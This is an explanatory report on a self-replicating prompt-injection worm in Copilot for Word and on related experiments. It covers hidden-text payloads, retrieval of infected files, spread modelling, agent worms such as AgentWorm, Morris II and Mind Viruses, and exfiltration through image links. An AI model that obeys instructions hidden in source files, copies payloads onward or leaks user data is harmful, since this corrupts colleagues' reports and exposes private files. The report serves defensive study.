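In the market-analysis example, the employee picks the infected file. The Next Web quotes Måløy as writing that attackers "only need to share a malicious document with the victim". Once the worm has spread to another document, the attackers don't need to share anything more, because colleagues pass the newly infected documents around themselves.

The worm spreads more slowly because someone has to choose the file, but users don't always choose files one at a time. In April 2025, Microsoft let Word users point Copilot to a whole folder in OneDrive or SharePoint, its system for shared company files. Someone who picks a folder of last year's reports may not know everything in it.

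### Starting a new document from a carrier

"Template" can mean two things in an office. Often it is just an old report, such as last quarter's, that an employee saves under a new name and updates with new dates and numbers. A formal Word template is a separate file type, usually with the extension .dotx, and Word copies its contents into each new document that someone starts from it. Companies use these for letters, standard contracts and similar documents.

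In both cases, Word copies the white text along with everything else, so an employee who has never used Copilot can create a new document that carries the payload. The copy is exact because no model has to write it. If someone later has Copilot edit that document, the payload may enter the context with the rest of the text and change the figures. This last step is an inference, since the published accounts describe a payload that arrives from a source file, not one already in the document that Copilot is editing.

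Joos writes that the attack triggers again when someone uses an infected document as a template. But Joos was summarising Måløy's post, in which a colleague uses the infected report as source material, so Joos was probably using "template" loosely and not describing a separate test.

Copilot also has a feature that falls between the first two routes. According to Microsoft's *Draft and add content with Copilot in Word*, it can start from a template or existing document and write new content in the same format and structure. Because the model writes the new text, the payload spreads only if the model follows its instructions.

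It is unclear whether Copilot can read template files directly. A Microsoft help page lists .dot and .dotx among the files users can add to Copilot's work chat, but according to an AI-generated answer on a forum run by Microsoft (2026), Copilot doesn't support .dotx. The help page is the better source, but the question matters little for this route because a document started from a template is normally an ordinary .docx file, which Copilot can read.

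Getting into a formal template is the harder step for the worm. "Edit with Copilot" writes only to the open document, so the payload can't make it alter the company's templates in the background. Somebody would have to turn an infected report into a template, or use Copilot to write a new template from an infected source. This would be rare, but an infected template could stay in use for years.

### How Work IQ finds a file

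Work IQ is the part of Copilot that connects it to a user's work. Microsoft's *A closer look at Work IQ* (Patton, 2026) describes three layers. The data layer holds files, emails, meetings and similar items. The context layer records how people work and whom they work with, and the third layer contains skills and tools for particular tasks, such as finding a document.

The search relies on what Microsoft calls a semantic index. The software represents each piece of text as a vector, a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A search for "dog" can then find a document that mentions only pets. With Måløy's example, the selection would go roughly like this:

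1. The employee saves the market analysis in OneDrive and forgets about it.
2. The software adds the file to the index.
3. Some weeks later, the employee asks Copilot for a quarterly financial report and names no source.
4. The software looks for files that match the request in wording or meaning, and leaves out any that the employee may not open.
5. It passes on what Patton calls "a bounded set of relevant candidates". If the market analysis is in that set and its text reaches the model, the payload does too.

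Måløy showed that Copilot can pick an infected file this way. The intermediate steps come from Microsoft's general description of the index, and the details inside Word may differ.

The employee can easily miss all of this. Microsoft builds the index automatically, and administrators can't turn it off, although they can exclude particular SharePoint sites. According to Microsoft, the software indexes new files daily on sites that at least two people can access, and it immediately indexes changes to files already in the index. A report that picks up the payload in the morning could therefore appear in a colleague's search the same day.

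Opening an infected file does not trigger the payload, but it may make a later trigger more likely. When someone shares a document through a link that works for the whole company, Microsoft adds it to the personal index of each person who clicks the link. Copilot could therefore find an infected report a month after an employee opened it and dismissed it as useless.

The copies may also be easier to find than the original. Microsoft's search ranks results partly by the user's connections to other people, so a report by someone on the same team may rank above a download from a stranger. Last quarter's report also matches the subject of a request to write a quarterly report much better than a market analysis does.

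Måløy tested this with OneDrive. Work IQ also draws on SharePoint, emails and chats. A carrier there might work equally well, but *Hidden instructions in the document* rightly advises treating places outside the demonstration as "untested rather than cleared".

### A simple model of the spread

Epidemiologists use R for the average number of people that one infected person infects. For documents, R can stand for the average number of new carriers that one carrier produces:

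> R = people who can reach the file × share who use it with the assistant × chance that the model obeys × chance that it copies the payload intact

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 20 people can open an infected report and 10% of them use it with Copilot. The injected prompt works half the time, and 80% of the copies are intact. Then R = 20 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8.

The first carrier produces 0.8 new ones on average, those produce 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and so on. Including the first, a chain averages 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ... = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 carriers before it dies out. Individual chains vary a lot. Each of the 20 people has a 4% chance of producing a new carrier, so if they act independently, there is a 44% chance that none of them does and the worm never spreads beyond the first document.

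If R is above 1, the expected number of carriers grows with each round. A small change can push R past 1. If 15% of people used the report with Copilot instead of 10%, R would be 1.2. Search could raise R further in a large shared library, even if Copilot seldom picked the file. If 500 people can reach the file and Copilot has a 1% chance of using it for each person, R = 500 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 2.

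If people use an infected template for 30 documents that they write with Copilot's help, the 30 replaces the first two factors, and R for this template is 30 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 12. The 12 new carriers are ordinary reports with an R of 0.8, so each leads to about five carriers, counting itself, and the template produces about 60 in all. The chain then dies out unless one of those reports also becomes a template. If one carrier in 56 did, the average R would be exactly 1, so a worm could come close to sustaining itself even if nearly all of its carriers were ordinary reports.

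The figure of 12 assumes that Copilot writes each new document and has to copy the payload into it. If people start from a copy that Word has made, all 30 documents contain the payload from the beginning, and how often the model follows the payload's instructions affects only how many documents get wrong figures.

The model assumes that:

- Each use is independent. In practice, everyone in a company uses the same few AI models, so a payload that fails for one employee will probably fail for many others. An update could bring R close to zero across the whole company overnight.
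- Each carrier infects different documents. But colleagues draw on the same folders, and a report written from two carriers is still only one new carrier. The model therefore overestimates the spread once a folder contains many infected files.
- People keep every draft. If they threw away a tenth of them, R would fall from 0.8 to 0.72 and the average chain from 5 carriers to about 3.6.
- Conditions stay the same for as long as the chain lasts. R also contains no measure of time, and five carriers could take a week or two years.

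Nobody has measured these values in a real organisation. A company could look up how many people can open a file, and perhaps estimate from its logs how often they use such files with Copilot. The chance that Copilot follows the payload's instructions is harder to estimate, because it depends on their wording and Måløy published no success rate. So this model of the worm's spread can't predict an outbreak. It is more useful for deciding which documents to check, and a template that the whole company uses needs much more checking than a report that three people will read.

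### What ends a chain and what prolongs it

Retyping is the simplest way to end a chain, since a colleague who reads the quarterly report and types its conclusions into a new document does not copy the payload. Copying a single visible paragraph also leaves the payload out, but pasting the whole document with its formatting also copies the hidden white text.

The chain may also end if the model copies only part of the payload, or if someone deletes the hidden passage without knowing it is there. In Måløy's demonstration, Copilot put the payload at the end of the report, where it would look like blank space, and a colleague might delete it to get rid of an empty page.

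However, a carrier does not recover as a sick person does, because the text in a file does not degrade. Smith notes that a carrier can remain dormant while people share it normally. An infected annual report might do nothing for eleven months and then become the main source for the next one. A document's R therefore has to account for every use over its whole life, which may continue long after people have forgotten where the document came from.

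Better search makes old files more likely to turn up in results. Microsoft's index leaves out SharePoint data that a company has formally archived, but an old report in a normal folder stays searchable. Patton mentions new skills that help Copilot answer questions about "vague and hard-to-find archived information". These skills help someone who half remembers a document from three years ago, but they could also retrieve a carrier that everybody had forgotten.

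The longer a payload lies dormant in a file, the more chances it has to spread, but Microsoft also has more time to block it. An old payload may therefore no longer work when an assistant reads it. Microsoft's first mitigation stopped Måløy's original wording, so any carriers with that wording would have become harmless in the updated product, at least for a while.

A chain of infection lasts longer when shared libraries let more people reach each infected file and when trust in colleagues makes people more willing to use it.

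### Why tracing and cleaning up are hard

A company that finds the payload in one report must trace it back to its source file and forward to every document made from the report. Smith advises pausing the sharing of all these files and recording the prompt, source files, user and time behind each one. This is good advice, but it assumes that the company can still find that information.

Word may contain some of the evidence. According to Office Watch's *What the !@^?*, Copilot in Word shows citations when its response includes information from Work IQ sources. Earlier versions of a document can show when the figures changed. Microsoft explains that Word also records Copilot's edits as tracked changes if the user has Track Changes on. But a file could supply the payload without any information worth citing, and people often remove citations and accept all changes before they send a report.

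According to TechRadar, Måløy suggests that documents written with AI should carry metadata listing their sources and the model's edits. An investigator could then trace an infection from one report to the next, though the metadata wouldn't prevent an injection. It would help less if someone copied an infected file without Copilot, unless the metadata stayed with the copy.

Working forwards is harder because the wrong figures can spread further than the payload. In the template example, the model follows the hidden instructions in 15 of the 30 documents but copies the payload intact in only 12. The other three may have halved figures and little or no hidden text, so a search for the payload could miss them. The colleague who retyped the quarterly report's conclusions stopped the payload from spreading further along that chain but may well have passed on the wrong revenue.

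Staff can also send carriers to other departments and partner organisations through SharePoint, Teams or email, according to Cyber Security News. After the company cleans its own folders, a partner may reintroduce the worm by returning a revised version of an infected contract six months later. Restoring an old backup could also bring it back. If a clean-up misses even one carrier, the company may have to repeat it.

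### The precedent of macro viruses

Word documents have spread infections through offices before, as with the macro virus Concept in 1995. When someone opened an infected file, the virus copied its macros into Normal.dot, the global template that Word loads every time it starts. From then on, Word added the macros to documents the person saved with Save As. Concept did no deliberate damage, and one of its macros contained only a remark that this was enough to prove the author's point. It spread widely, and Microsoft accidentally shipped it on a CD-ROM.

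Concept had a high reproduction number because it infected Word's global template. Opening one infected file was enough to infect a person's later documents, without any further mistake on their part. The Copilot worm has not been shown to change a global template, and the model has to follow the injected instructions again at each hop.

Melissa, which appeared in March 1999, also infected the global template, but it spread by email as well. When someone opened an infected document, Melissa used Outlook to send itself to the first 50 entries in each of the person's address lists. With 50 recipients, R would exceed 1 if more than 2% of them opened the file on a vulnerable computer. Within days, large companies were shutting down their email systems to stop it. In Måløy's demonstration, by contrast, the payload only edits a document, and people send the document themselves.

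Antivirus programs began detecting these viruses, but changes to Office mattered too. Word 97 warned people before opening a file with macros, although they could click past the warning. Word 2000 by default ran only macros with a digital signature from a source the user trusted. In 2007, Microsoft introduced the .docx format, which cannot contain macros, so documents with macros needed a different extension. In 2022, it began blocking macros by default in files from the internet. This came 27 years after Concept, partly because many companies depended on macros for legitimate work.

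Microsoft could do all this because a macro is a separate part of the file. Word can refuse to run it and still display the document, and most people who receive a report never notice the difference. A payload in plain language can't be blocked this way because it is the same kind of text as the rest of the report, which an assistant has to read in order to summarise it or draft anything from it. Malwarebytes explains how to turn Copilot off in Word, but that removes the whole assistant, while disabling macros leaves Word usable.

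Forbidding everything that looks like an instruction would also not help, because templates are full of instructions that people want the assistant to follow, such as "insert a summary of no more than 200 words here". A rule could instead depend on where a file came from. Microsoft took this approach in 2022, when Office began to block macros by default in files with a mark that Windows puts on downloads. Copilot could refuse to read files with that mark, which would keep the tampered market analysis out of the context. But the rule would not stop a payload that had already reached the quarterly report, because a colleague wrote that report inside the company and the file has no such mark.

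## What have other experiments shown about self-copying prompts and hijacked assistants?

Researchers have tested other systems, starting with email assistants in 2024, and measured how often a hop succeeds and how many hops a payload can survive. Måløy's demonstration did not establish either figure.

### Morris II, a worm for email assistants

In 2023, Greshake and colleagues got a mock email assistant to forward planted instructions, but only as a demonstration. In *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024), Cohen, Bitton and Nassi ran thousands of trials with a worm they named Morris II, after the Morris worm of 1988.

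Their assistants used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a database for relevant text and adds it to the context before the model writes. Copilot's search through Work IQ does a similar job. In the experiment the database was the user's mail. The worm spreads like this:

1. The attacker sends an email that contains the payload, and the recipient's software stores it with the other mail.
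2. The recipient later asks the assistant to draft a message. The software retrieves emails on similar subjects, and the attacker's may be one of them.
3. The model follows the payload. It adds private details from the other retrieved emails to the draft, along with a copy of the payload.
4. The user sends the message, and the next person's software stores it.

Cohen and colleagues call the attacker's text an adversarial self-replicating prompt. It has three parts: a jailbreak (*j*), which is text meant to make a model set aside its rules, an instruction to copy (*r*) and a harmful task (*m*). If G is the model and ‖ means that one text follows another, the prompt has to satisfy

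> G(pre₁ ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ suf₁) → pre₂ ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ p ‖ suf₂

Here "pre" and "suf" are harmless text that may change each time, placed before and after the prompt, and *p* is the result of the harmful task, such as a list of phone numbers. Since the output contains *j*, *r* and *m* unchanged, it can serve as the next input. Måløy's payload also fits this pattern, although it may not have needed a separate jailbreak, because it presented the copying as source tracking.

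For the main test, the researchers took 100 emails from each of 20 employees of Enron, an energy company whose mail became public after its collapse. They added the worm to each mailbox and had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, write new emails from a subject line, expand short drafts and answer incoming mail, 1,000 times each. The success rate they report combines whether the software retrieved the worm, whether the model copied it character for character, and whether the output contained at least one private detail. With 20 emails in the context, the rate was about 20% for replies and expanded drafts. It was lower for new emails because the subject lines rarely resembled the worm.

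Cohen and colleagues conclude that the worm would reach a new assistant about once in every five emails. This rate depends heavily on the small size of the test mailboxes. The software retrieved 20 emails, about a fifth of each mailbox, so picking emails at random would also have retrieved the worm about a fifth of the time. In a separate test, the software retrieved 70% of a mailbox. It included the worm 77.1% of the time if the email began with the opening of Wikipedia's article on Enron, which is only slightly better than chance, and 19.5% of the time if it began with friendly greetings. In a mailbox of 10,000 messages, 20 emails picked at random would include the worm once in 500 drafts. An attacker could improve on that by writing about something the victim often deals with.

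Once the worm was in the context, the model copied it reliably. The researchers simulated 50 chains of 20 employees and put the worm into the context at every hop, so that only the copying could fail. Through the 11th hop, more than 90% of the outputs contained an exact copy and some private data. By the 20th hop, the rate had fallen to between 40% and 80%, depending on how many emails the model had to read. If a chain never recovers from a bad copy, 90% after 11 hops implies a success rate of about 99% per hop.

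The choice of model also mattered. With ten emails in the context, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed near 100% for all 20 hops, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell to 64% by the last. This is the best evidence that copying errors add up, though slowly enough for a chain to become quite long.

Cohen and colleagues ran all of this on their own email program and did not attack a real product. Their worm was also easy to see. They note that an attacker could hide the prompt, but that a user who read the draft would still see the private details at the end.

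The paper's title calls the worm "zero-click", which can mislead. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the recipient need not open an attachment or follow a link, but the software must still store, retrieve and process the message. Someone also normally asks for the draft and sends it, much as someone has to ask Copilot for a report.

*Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) repeated the attack on Falcon3, a freely downloadable model from December 2024, and it worked too. All these models are now old, so the 2026 experiments are a better guide to current ones.

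### Prompts that pass between cooperating agents

An AI agent is a model that can act through tools, for example by running commands or sending messages. Some systems divide a task among several agents, which pass their results to each other. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) studied prompts that travel with those results.

This gives an attacker more reach than a single hijacked model would. The agent that reads web pages may have no access to a customer database, but it may send its notes to an agent that does. Lee and Tiwari found that prompts that copied themselves were usually more successful than prompts that did not. They also tracked how a prompt spread through simulated groups of 10 to 50 agents. No person had to approve or reuse anything between hops, so the simulations don't include the time a document spends waiting in a folder.

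*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with a different kind of payload. Its "mind viruses" are ideas or goals that an agent adopts and then recommends to others, such as a love of whales or a belief that AI should dominate humans. Six coding agents shared a project, and the researchers gave one of them standing instructions to spread the idea. Another model had improved those instructions over many rounds by keeping the versions that spread best. At the end, the researchers counted an agent as infected only if its memory file clearly argued for the idea.

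Benign ideas spread in all the models compared except one, which failed to write the idea down. The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents using DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B or Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Spread also dropped sharply when the first agent could reach the rest of the team only through one other agent, because the message often failed at the second hop. A short warning about such ideas in the agents' standing instructions made them almost immune.

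These agents had to be persuaded by an open message from a colleague, whereas Måløy's payload passed as part of the user's request. A model that resists conversion to an ideology may still add what looks like a note about sources to a report. The result is more relevant to the payload's harmful instructions, which models may refuse more often than the instructions to copy it.

### Coding assistants and shared code

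Programmers keep their code in repositories, shared folders that record every change. A coding assistant reads the files in a repository, edits them and saves the result where colleagues will use it, so a repository is much like a company's folder of reports.

The closest parallel to the Word worm is CopyPasta, an attack developed by the security company HiddenLayer. The payload poses as an important licence text that the assistant must include as a comment in every file it edits. HiddenLayer put it in a comment in a README, the file that introduces a project. The comment is invisible in the formatted view, but the coding assistant Cursor reads the raw text. Many code files have licence notices at the top, so the copying looks routine, as it did in Word.

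Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace The Red, built a worm called AgentHopper that spreads through code repositories. According to Embrace The Red's *AgentHopper*, the injected prompt gets a developer's assistant to download and run a program, which adds the prompt to other repositories on the computer and uploads the changes. The cycle can start again when another developer downloads the code and has an assistant work on it.

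Assistants have different weaknesses, so Rehberger wrote instructions that apply only when a particular assistant reads them, according to heise online's *39C3*, which covers a talk from December 2025. daily.dev's *AgentHopper* lists the targets as GitHub Copilot, Amazon Q, AWS Kiro and Amp Code. The flaw in GitHub Copilot (CVE-2025-53773) let an injected prompt change the assistant's settings so that it would run commands without asking the developer.

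The makers of all four assistants have since fixed the flaws that AgentHopper exploited. They could do so because AgentHopper depended on an assistant running a program without permission, which a vendor can forbid. CopyPasta and the Word worm only need the assistant to write text into a file, which it does routinely. AgentHopper's copies, however, are always exact because an ordinary program makes them.

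*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) divides attacks into stages such as entry, persistence and spread. It notes that AgentHopper uses repositories both to persist and to spread. An infected Word report also lets a worm do both.

### Agent worms in 2026

The largest experiment is Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*. They attacked OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to chat services. It had more than 40,000 active installations. OpenClaw reads a file of instructions at the start of every session, and the worm works by getting itself into that file:

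1. An infected agent in a shared chat persuades another agent to add the payload to its instruction file.
2. When the second agent restarts, it reads the file and carries out the harmful task.
3. The file also tells the agent to pass the payload on, so it does this whenever it speaks in a shared chat.

The infected agent could pass on the payload by sending a link to a web page, recommending an add-on package called a skill, or sending the whole text in a message. Zhang and colleagues combined these three methods with three harmful tasks and five models, and ran 50 trials of each combination, 2,250 in all. The attack succeeded in 63% of trials, meaning that the agent saved the payload, carried out the task after a restart and passed the payload on. The success rate ranged from 40% with Kimi K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax-M2.5, and from 51% for links to 82% for skills.

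In a further test of 90 chains of up to five hops, the success rate per hop was 96% for skills, 86% for links and 74% for messages. At those rates, a payload would survive five hops 82% of the time as a skill but only 22% of the time as a message. The gap arises because a skill is a file that reaches each agent unchanged, while a model has to write the message out again at each hop. The wording grew weaker as this happened, with a "Coordinator directive" turning into a "Peer suggestion", for example.

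The 74% for *AgentWorm* and the 99% per hop for Morris II measure different things. The model in Morris II only had to repeat text it had just read, while the next agent in *AgentWorm* also had to rewrite its own instructions.

If an agent hesitated, the infected agent could also try to persuade it by sending more messages, for up to eight turns per attempt and three attempts per trial. The success rate on the first attempt averaged 46% across the five models. With retries, the rate for DeepSeek V3.2 rose from 54% to 78% without any clever change of approach.

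Zhang and colleagues write that success did not depend on the harmful task, but their own results make this doubtful. The success rate was 69% for collecting information about the computer and 57% for fetching further orders from the attacker's website. For GLM-5 with messages, the rates were 62% and 16%, respectively. These results agree better with Papadopoulos and colleagues' finding that harmful payloads spread less well.

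Some agents spread the worm without carrying out its harmful task. Kimi K2.5 spread the payload in 55% of trials but carried out the harmful task in 48%, partly because it refused to run suspicious commands after a restart. Similarly, a Word report with correct figures and a hidden payload would carry the worm without any visible sign of harm.

Zhang and colleagues calculate R = 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 for the most compliant model. They measured the 0.84 but assumed that each agent meets five others per round. The agents in the experiment all ran on one machine and communicated through a simulated chat. The rates also apply to OpenClaw's default settings. Its optional sandbox, which limits what the agent can do to the computer, stopped the attack completely, but none of the public installations the researchers surveyed had turned on the controls that would have broken the attack's cycle.

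Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, passed a payload through three hops between different agent programs. Earlier worms could fail because agents often summarise a text before passing it on. To address this, Zha and Wang used one model to propose payloads, a second to summarise or paraphrase them as an agent might, and a third to judge whether the result would still work. They withheld detailed results while the developers fixed their programs, and describe compliance only as "high" or "lower", so the experiment is hard to compare with the others.

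Their description of the danger is still useful for documents. It has three steps in a fixed order. First comes a write, in which an agent saves the attacker's text, then a read, in which a model later receives that text, and finally a harmful action. In Word, the write leaves a hidden copy of the text in the report, the read happens when a colleague uses the report as a source, and the action puts false figures in the next report.

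Success rates depend heavily on the set-up. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 attack methods on a six-agent system and measured an overall success rate of 31.2%, half of what *AgentWorm* found. Adding four defences reduced the 31.2% rate to 4.2%.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a different threat, a worm that carries its own language model, which examines each computer and works out how to break into it. The worm does not need the victim to have an AI assistant, so the results provide little evidence about attacks that spread through documents.

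### What a document worm could steal

Måløy's worm changed figures, but an assistant that reads several files for one report could also be told to collect information from them. Morris II did this with email. When the model followed the worm's instruction to return email addresses from ten emails, 26% of the addresses it returned were not in those emails. With 100 emails, this rose to 37%. The model had often made up an address from somebody's name.

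To steal information, an attacker has to receive it as well as collect it. Morris II's prompt controlled what an email said but not where it went, so private details reached the user's ordinary correspondents, which would embarrass the user but not help the attacker. Attacks on Microsoft's assistants have sent information to the attacker in several ways.

EchoLeak, an attack that the company Aim Security disclosed in 2025, stole data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. The Next Web describes it as a "zero-click" attack with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, in which Copilot automatically processed text that the attacker had planted. Copilot's answer then included an image whose web address contained the stolen data. When the user's browser tried to load the image, it sent the data to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw (CVE-2025-32711) in 2025, but has since faced related attacks that needed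 one click. One of these, Reprompt, targeted the personal version of Copilot, and Microsoft patched it in January 2026, five months after it was reported.

Images were the way out again in a test of Copilot Cowork, an agent that can work across a user's Microsoft files and messages. Willison (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, drew attention to it in May 2026. The full account is in PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*:

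1. The user uploads a skill file found online. Five of its 81 lines contain the injection.
2. The user asks Cowork for a review of the week's work, and Cowork follows the skill.
3. Cowork obtains download links for the user's recent files. Anyone who has such a link can download the file without signing in.
4. Cowork sends the user a Teams message that contains images, with the links hidden in the image addresses.
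5. The user opens the message, and Teams sends the links to the attacker's website as it loads the images.

According to Microsoft's documentation, Cowork asks for permission before it sends a message. PromptArmor found that it did not ask when the recipient was the user, presumably because a message to oneself seems harmless. The attack worked in all five attempts. That is too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since an attack that works 55% of the time would succeed five times in a row about 5% of the time. Even a 55% success rate would be alarming for an attack that steals financial files.

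Claude Opus 4.7, the more advanced model, searched for recent documents more thoroughly than the automatic selection of models did, so it leaked more of them.

PromptArmor presents this as a risk in Cowork's design and mentions no fix. It suggests that administrators block downloads from sensitive SharePoint sites. That would stop the links from working, but it would also prevent people from opening the files in Word.

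Måløy's two earlier findings of 2026 are also relevant to data theft. The Outlook attack that put internal material into a reply avoids the limit of Morris II, because a reply goes to whoever sent the email. According to stack.watch's *Outlook Copilot Tampering Vulnerability* (2026), the flaw, CVE-2026-55145, entered the public catalogue on 14 July 2026. That was two weeks before Måløy published the Word worm.

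STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-55145 — Outlook Copilot Tampering Vulnerability* (2026) rates the vulnerability's severity at 6.3 out of 10 and lists an official fix. Despite the word "tampering", the rating is high for loss of confidentiality and low for loss of integrity. The attack requires the user to take some action. Protection may also require a change of settings, since Microsoft advises customers to turn on labelling of emails from outside senders so that its software can isolate the untrusted text before Copilot receives it.

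The other finding was that a web page could make Copilot save an unwanted memory. CyberInsider contrasts the Word worm with Måløy's earlier work, which it says influenced a single AI interaction, but the saved memory also affected later sessions. Rehberger had found the problem first, as Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) acknowledges in a case study that also credits Måløy and Gal Zror. In Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, Rehberger combined a planted memory with data theft, so that the theft could continue across sessions. Microsoft has patched those flaws (CVE-2026-24299). It has also added protection against memory manipulation and a log of memory changes, and says the work is continuing.

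No published experiment has combined data theft with copying between Word documents, so the claim that a document worm could steal data is an inference from separate results. In the simplest version, the assistant would add private details from one source file to the hidden text of a new report, and the details would leave the company when somebody sent the report to a client. The attacker would have to be that client or get the file some other way. A theft like the one from Cowork would require an assistant that can send messages or load images from outside, and nobody has shown that the Word worm can make Copilot do either.

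### Which results apply to Word

The table compares the main experiments. "Nothing" in the third column means that the attack does not copy itself.

| Experiment | System | What copies the payload | Must a person act? | Measured success | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris II (Cohen and colleagues) | Simulated email assistants | The model | Normally: asks for a draft and sends it | About 20% of replies, with 20 of some 100 emails in the context | Laboratory only |
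| Prompt Infection (Lee and Tiwari) | Simulated groups of agents | The models | No | Usually higher than for prompts that do not copy themselves | Laboratory only |
| CopyPasta (HiddenLayer) | Cursor | The model | Yes: asks for edits to code | Demonstration | Shown in a real product |
| AgentHopper (Embrace The Red) | Four coding assistants | A program that the assistant runs | Yes: downloads code and uses an assistant | Demonstration | Flaws fixed |
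| AgentWorm (Zhang and colleagues) | OpenClaw | The model, or a shared file or web page | No, after the first infection | 63% of 2,250 trials | Sandbox stops it, but is optional |
| Mind Viruses (Papadopoulos and colleagues) | Teams of six coding agents | The models | No | Depends on the model and the idea | Laboratory only |
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Nothing | No click needed | Demonstration | Fixed in 2025 |
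| Cowork test (PromptArmor) | Copilot Cowork | Nothing | Yes: uploads a skill, asks for a review, opens a message | 5 of 5 | No fix mentioned |
| Måløy's memory finding | Microsoft's Copilot | Nothing; the memory persists | Yes: asks for a summary of a web page | Demonstration | Protections added |
| Måløy's Outlook finding | Copilot in Outlook | Nothing | Yes | Demonstration | Official fix, plus a recommended setting |
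| Måløy's worm | Copilot in Word | The model | Yes: drafts from a carrier and keeps the result | Two hops, no rate | Still worked at publication |

The reliability of copying in Morris II is the result that transfers best to Word. Repeating a payload from an email in the model's context is nearly the same task as repeating one from a source file in Copilot, so long chains of Word documents are plausible as far as copying goes. In Word, the copied text must also stay white and small, which the email experiment did not test.

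Its retrieval results apply only when Copilot searches for material itself. They suggest that Copilot would seldom retrieve a random carrier from a large library, but might often retrieve one on the subject of its search. If the user attaches the carrier, Copilot doesn't need to retrieve it, so this step cannot fail.

The OpenClaw success rates should not be used in the formula for R in an office. OpenClaw agents read the infected file at every start, whereas an infected Word document has no effect until someone uses it. A payload in Word also can't reply with a new argument when an assistant ignores it. Even the 46% success rate for first attempts, which allowed up to eight turns of conversation each, therefore comes from an easier situation for the attacker.

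The difference between skills and messages does carry over to the office. The equivalent of a skill is an infected report that someone saves under a new name, because Word copies the payload exactly. Such copies should keep a chain going longer than copies Copilot has to write out.

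## Why did the attack still work months after Microsoft was told?

Microsoft had known about Måløy's attack for 144 days when Måløy published it on 28 July 2026, and had changed Copilot twice in that time. After each change the old payloads stopped working, according to *Hidden instructions in the document*. But Copilot could still mistake text in a source file for part of the user's request, and Måløy got the attack working again both times with a different payload.

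Neglect doesn't explain the delay. Måløy opens the post by thanking Microsoft's product teams and the Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC), which handles reports of security flaws. iTnews also says Måløy was complimentary about the company's engagement.

The dates below come from Måløy's own timeline, except for the offer of two more weeks and the last successful test, which TechRadar reports.

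| Date in 2026 | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | 0 | Måløy reports the attack to MSRC, with videos and the exact prompts |
| 9 March | 3 | MSRC opens a case |
| 31 March | 25 | Microsoft confirms the behaviour and starts work on a mitigation |
| 3 April | 28 | First mitigation: the new "Edit with Copilot" goes live |
| 9 April | 34 | Måløy finds the original wording blocked, gets the attack working with a new payload and reports it |
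| 10 April | 35 | MSRC opens a second case |
| 8 June | 94 | Måløy postpones publication to 15 July at Microsoft's request |
| 14 July | 130 | Second mitigation: Microsoft upgrades the model to GPT-5.5 |
| 15 July | 131 | Måløy reproduces the worm with GPT-5.6 and offers Microsoft two more weeks |
| 28 July | 144 | Måløy publishes, with the attack still working |

### What the two mitigations changed

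The first mitigation went live three days after Microsoft confirmed the attack. Three days is too short to design a new editing feature, so Microsoft had probably already planned the release. It is unclear from Måløy's timeline which part of "Edit with Copilot" stopped the original payload. It could have been a filter for known attacks, new standing instructions or clearer markers of where a source file begins and ends. The Next Web describes the mitigation as a block on the exact wording of the prompt.

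The new version also gave carriers another way into the context, because it can search OneDrive for source files itself.

Måløy's 9 April payload was worded differently from the first and gave Copilot a different task, manipulating financial figures. The test therefore doesn't show which difference got the payload past the mitigation.

Copilot can treat instructions in a source file as the user's own, and the payload Måløy sent in March was one of countless ways to exploit that weakness. Blocking that payload is like blocking one known SQL injection, because other attacks still work. Sending commands and data to the database separately prevents SQL injection in general, but Microsoft had no equivalent for Copilot.

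The second mitigation, a model upgrade, was broader than a block on one wording. A new model processes every source file differently, so an upgrade can weaken many payloads at once, including unreported ones. The OpenClaw experiments showed that the choice of model matters. But the upgrade still left the text of source files and the user's request in the same context.

A mitigation can greatly reduce a worm's spread even if the class of attack still works. In the earlier example of a report that 20 people can open, the model obeyed the payload half the time and R was 0.8. If an upgrade made the model obey one time in twenty, R would drop to 0.08, and hardly any chain would get past the first document. R for the popular template would drop from 12 to 1.2, which is still above 1, so the template would still need attention. Måløy's retests can't show whether the mitigations had a similar effect,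 because the retests record only that the attack worked, not how often.

### The retest with GPT-5.6

Microsoft's second fix was an upgrade to GPT-5.5, but Måløy's entry for the next day lists GPT-5.6, then the latest model available. This is good evidence that a newer model alone does not stop the worm.

Måløy's entry for 15 July is weaker evidence about GPT-5.5. A newer model is usually more capable, but it isn't necessarily more resistant to a particular payload, and it may even follow hidden instructions more faithfully. GPT-5.5 could therefore have blocked a payload that then worked on GPT-5.6. Malwarebytes goes further than Måløy's entry and lists both models among the upgrades that the worm survived. Settling the matter would require running the same set of payloads many times on the old model, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

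The distinction hardly mattered to customers in July, since Måløy reported that the attack worked with all of Microsoft's current mitigations in place. It matters more for judging model upgrades as a defence. If resistance can vary between versions, Microsoft has to test for the worm again at every upgrade, including upgrades made for unrelated reasons.

### Microsoft's account and Måløy's

Microsoft told The Register that it had "addressed the findings reported by the researcher". For the wider class of risk, it pointed to defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that an attack that gets past one may fail at the next. It said these safeguards block malicious instructions at several points and help keep Copilot to the task the user asked for, and that it was continuously strengthening them. TechRadar notes that Microsoft gave no date for a complete fix.

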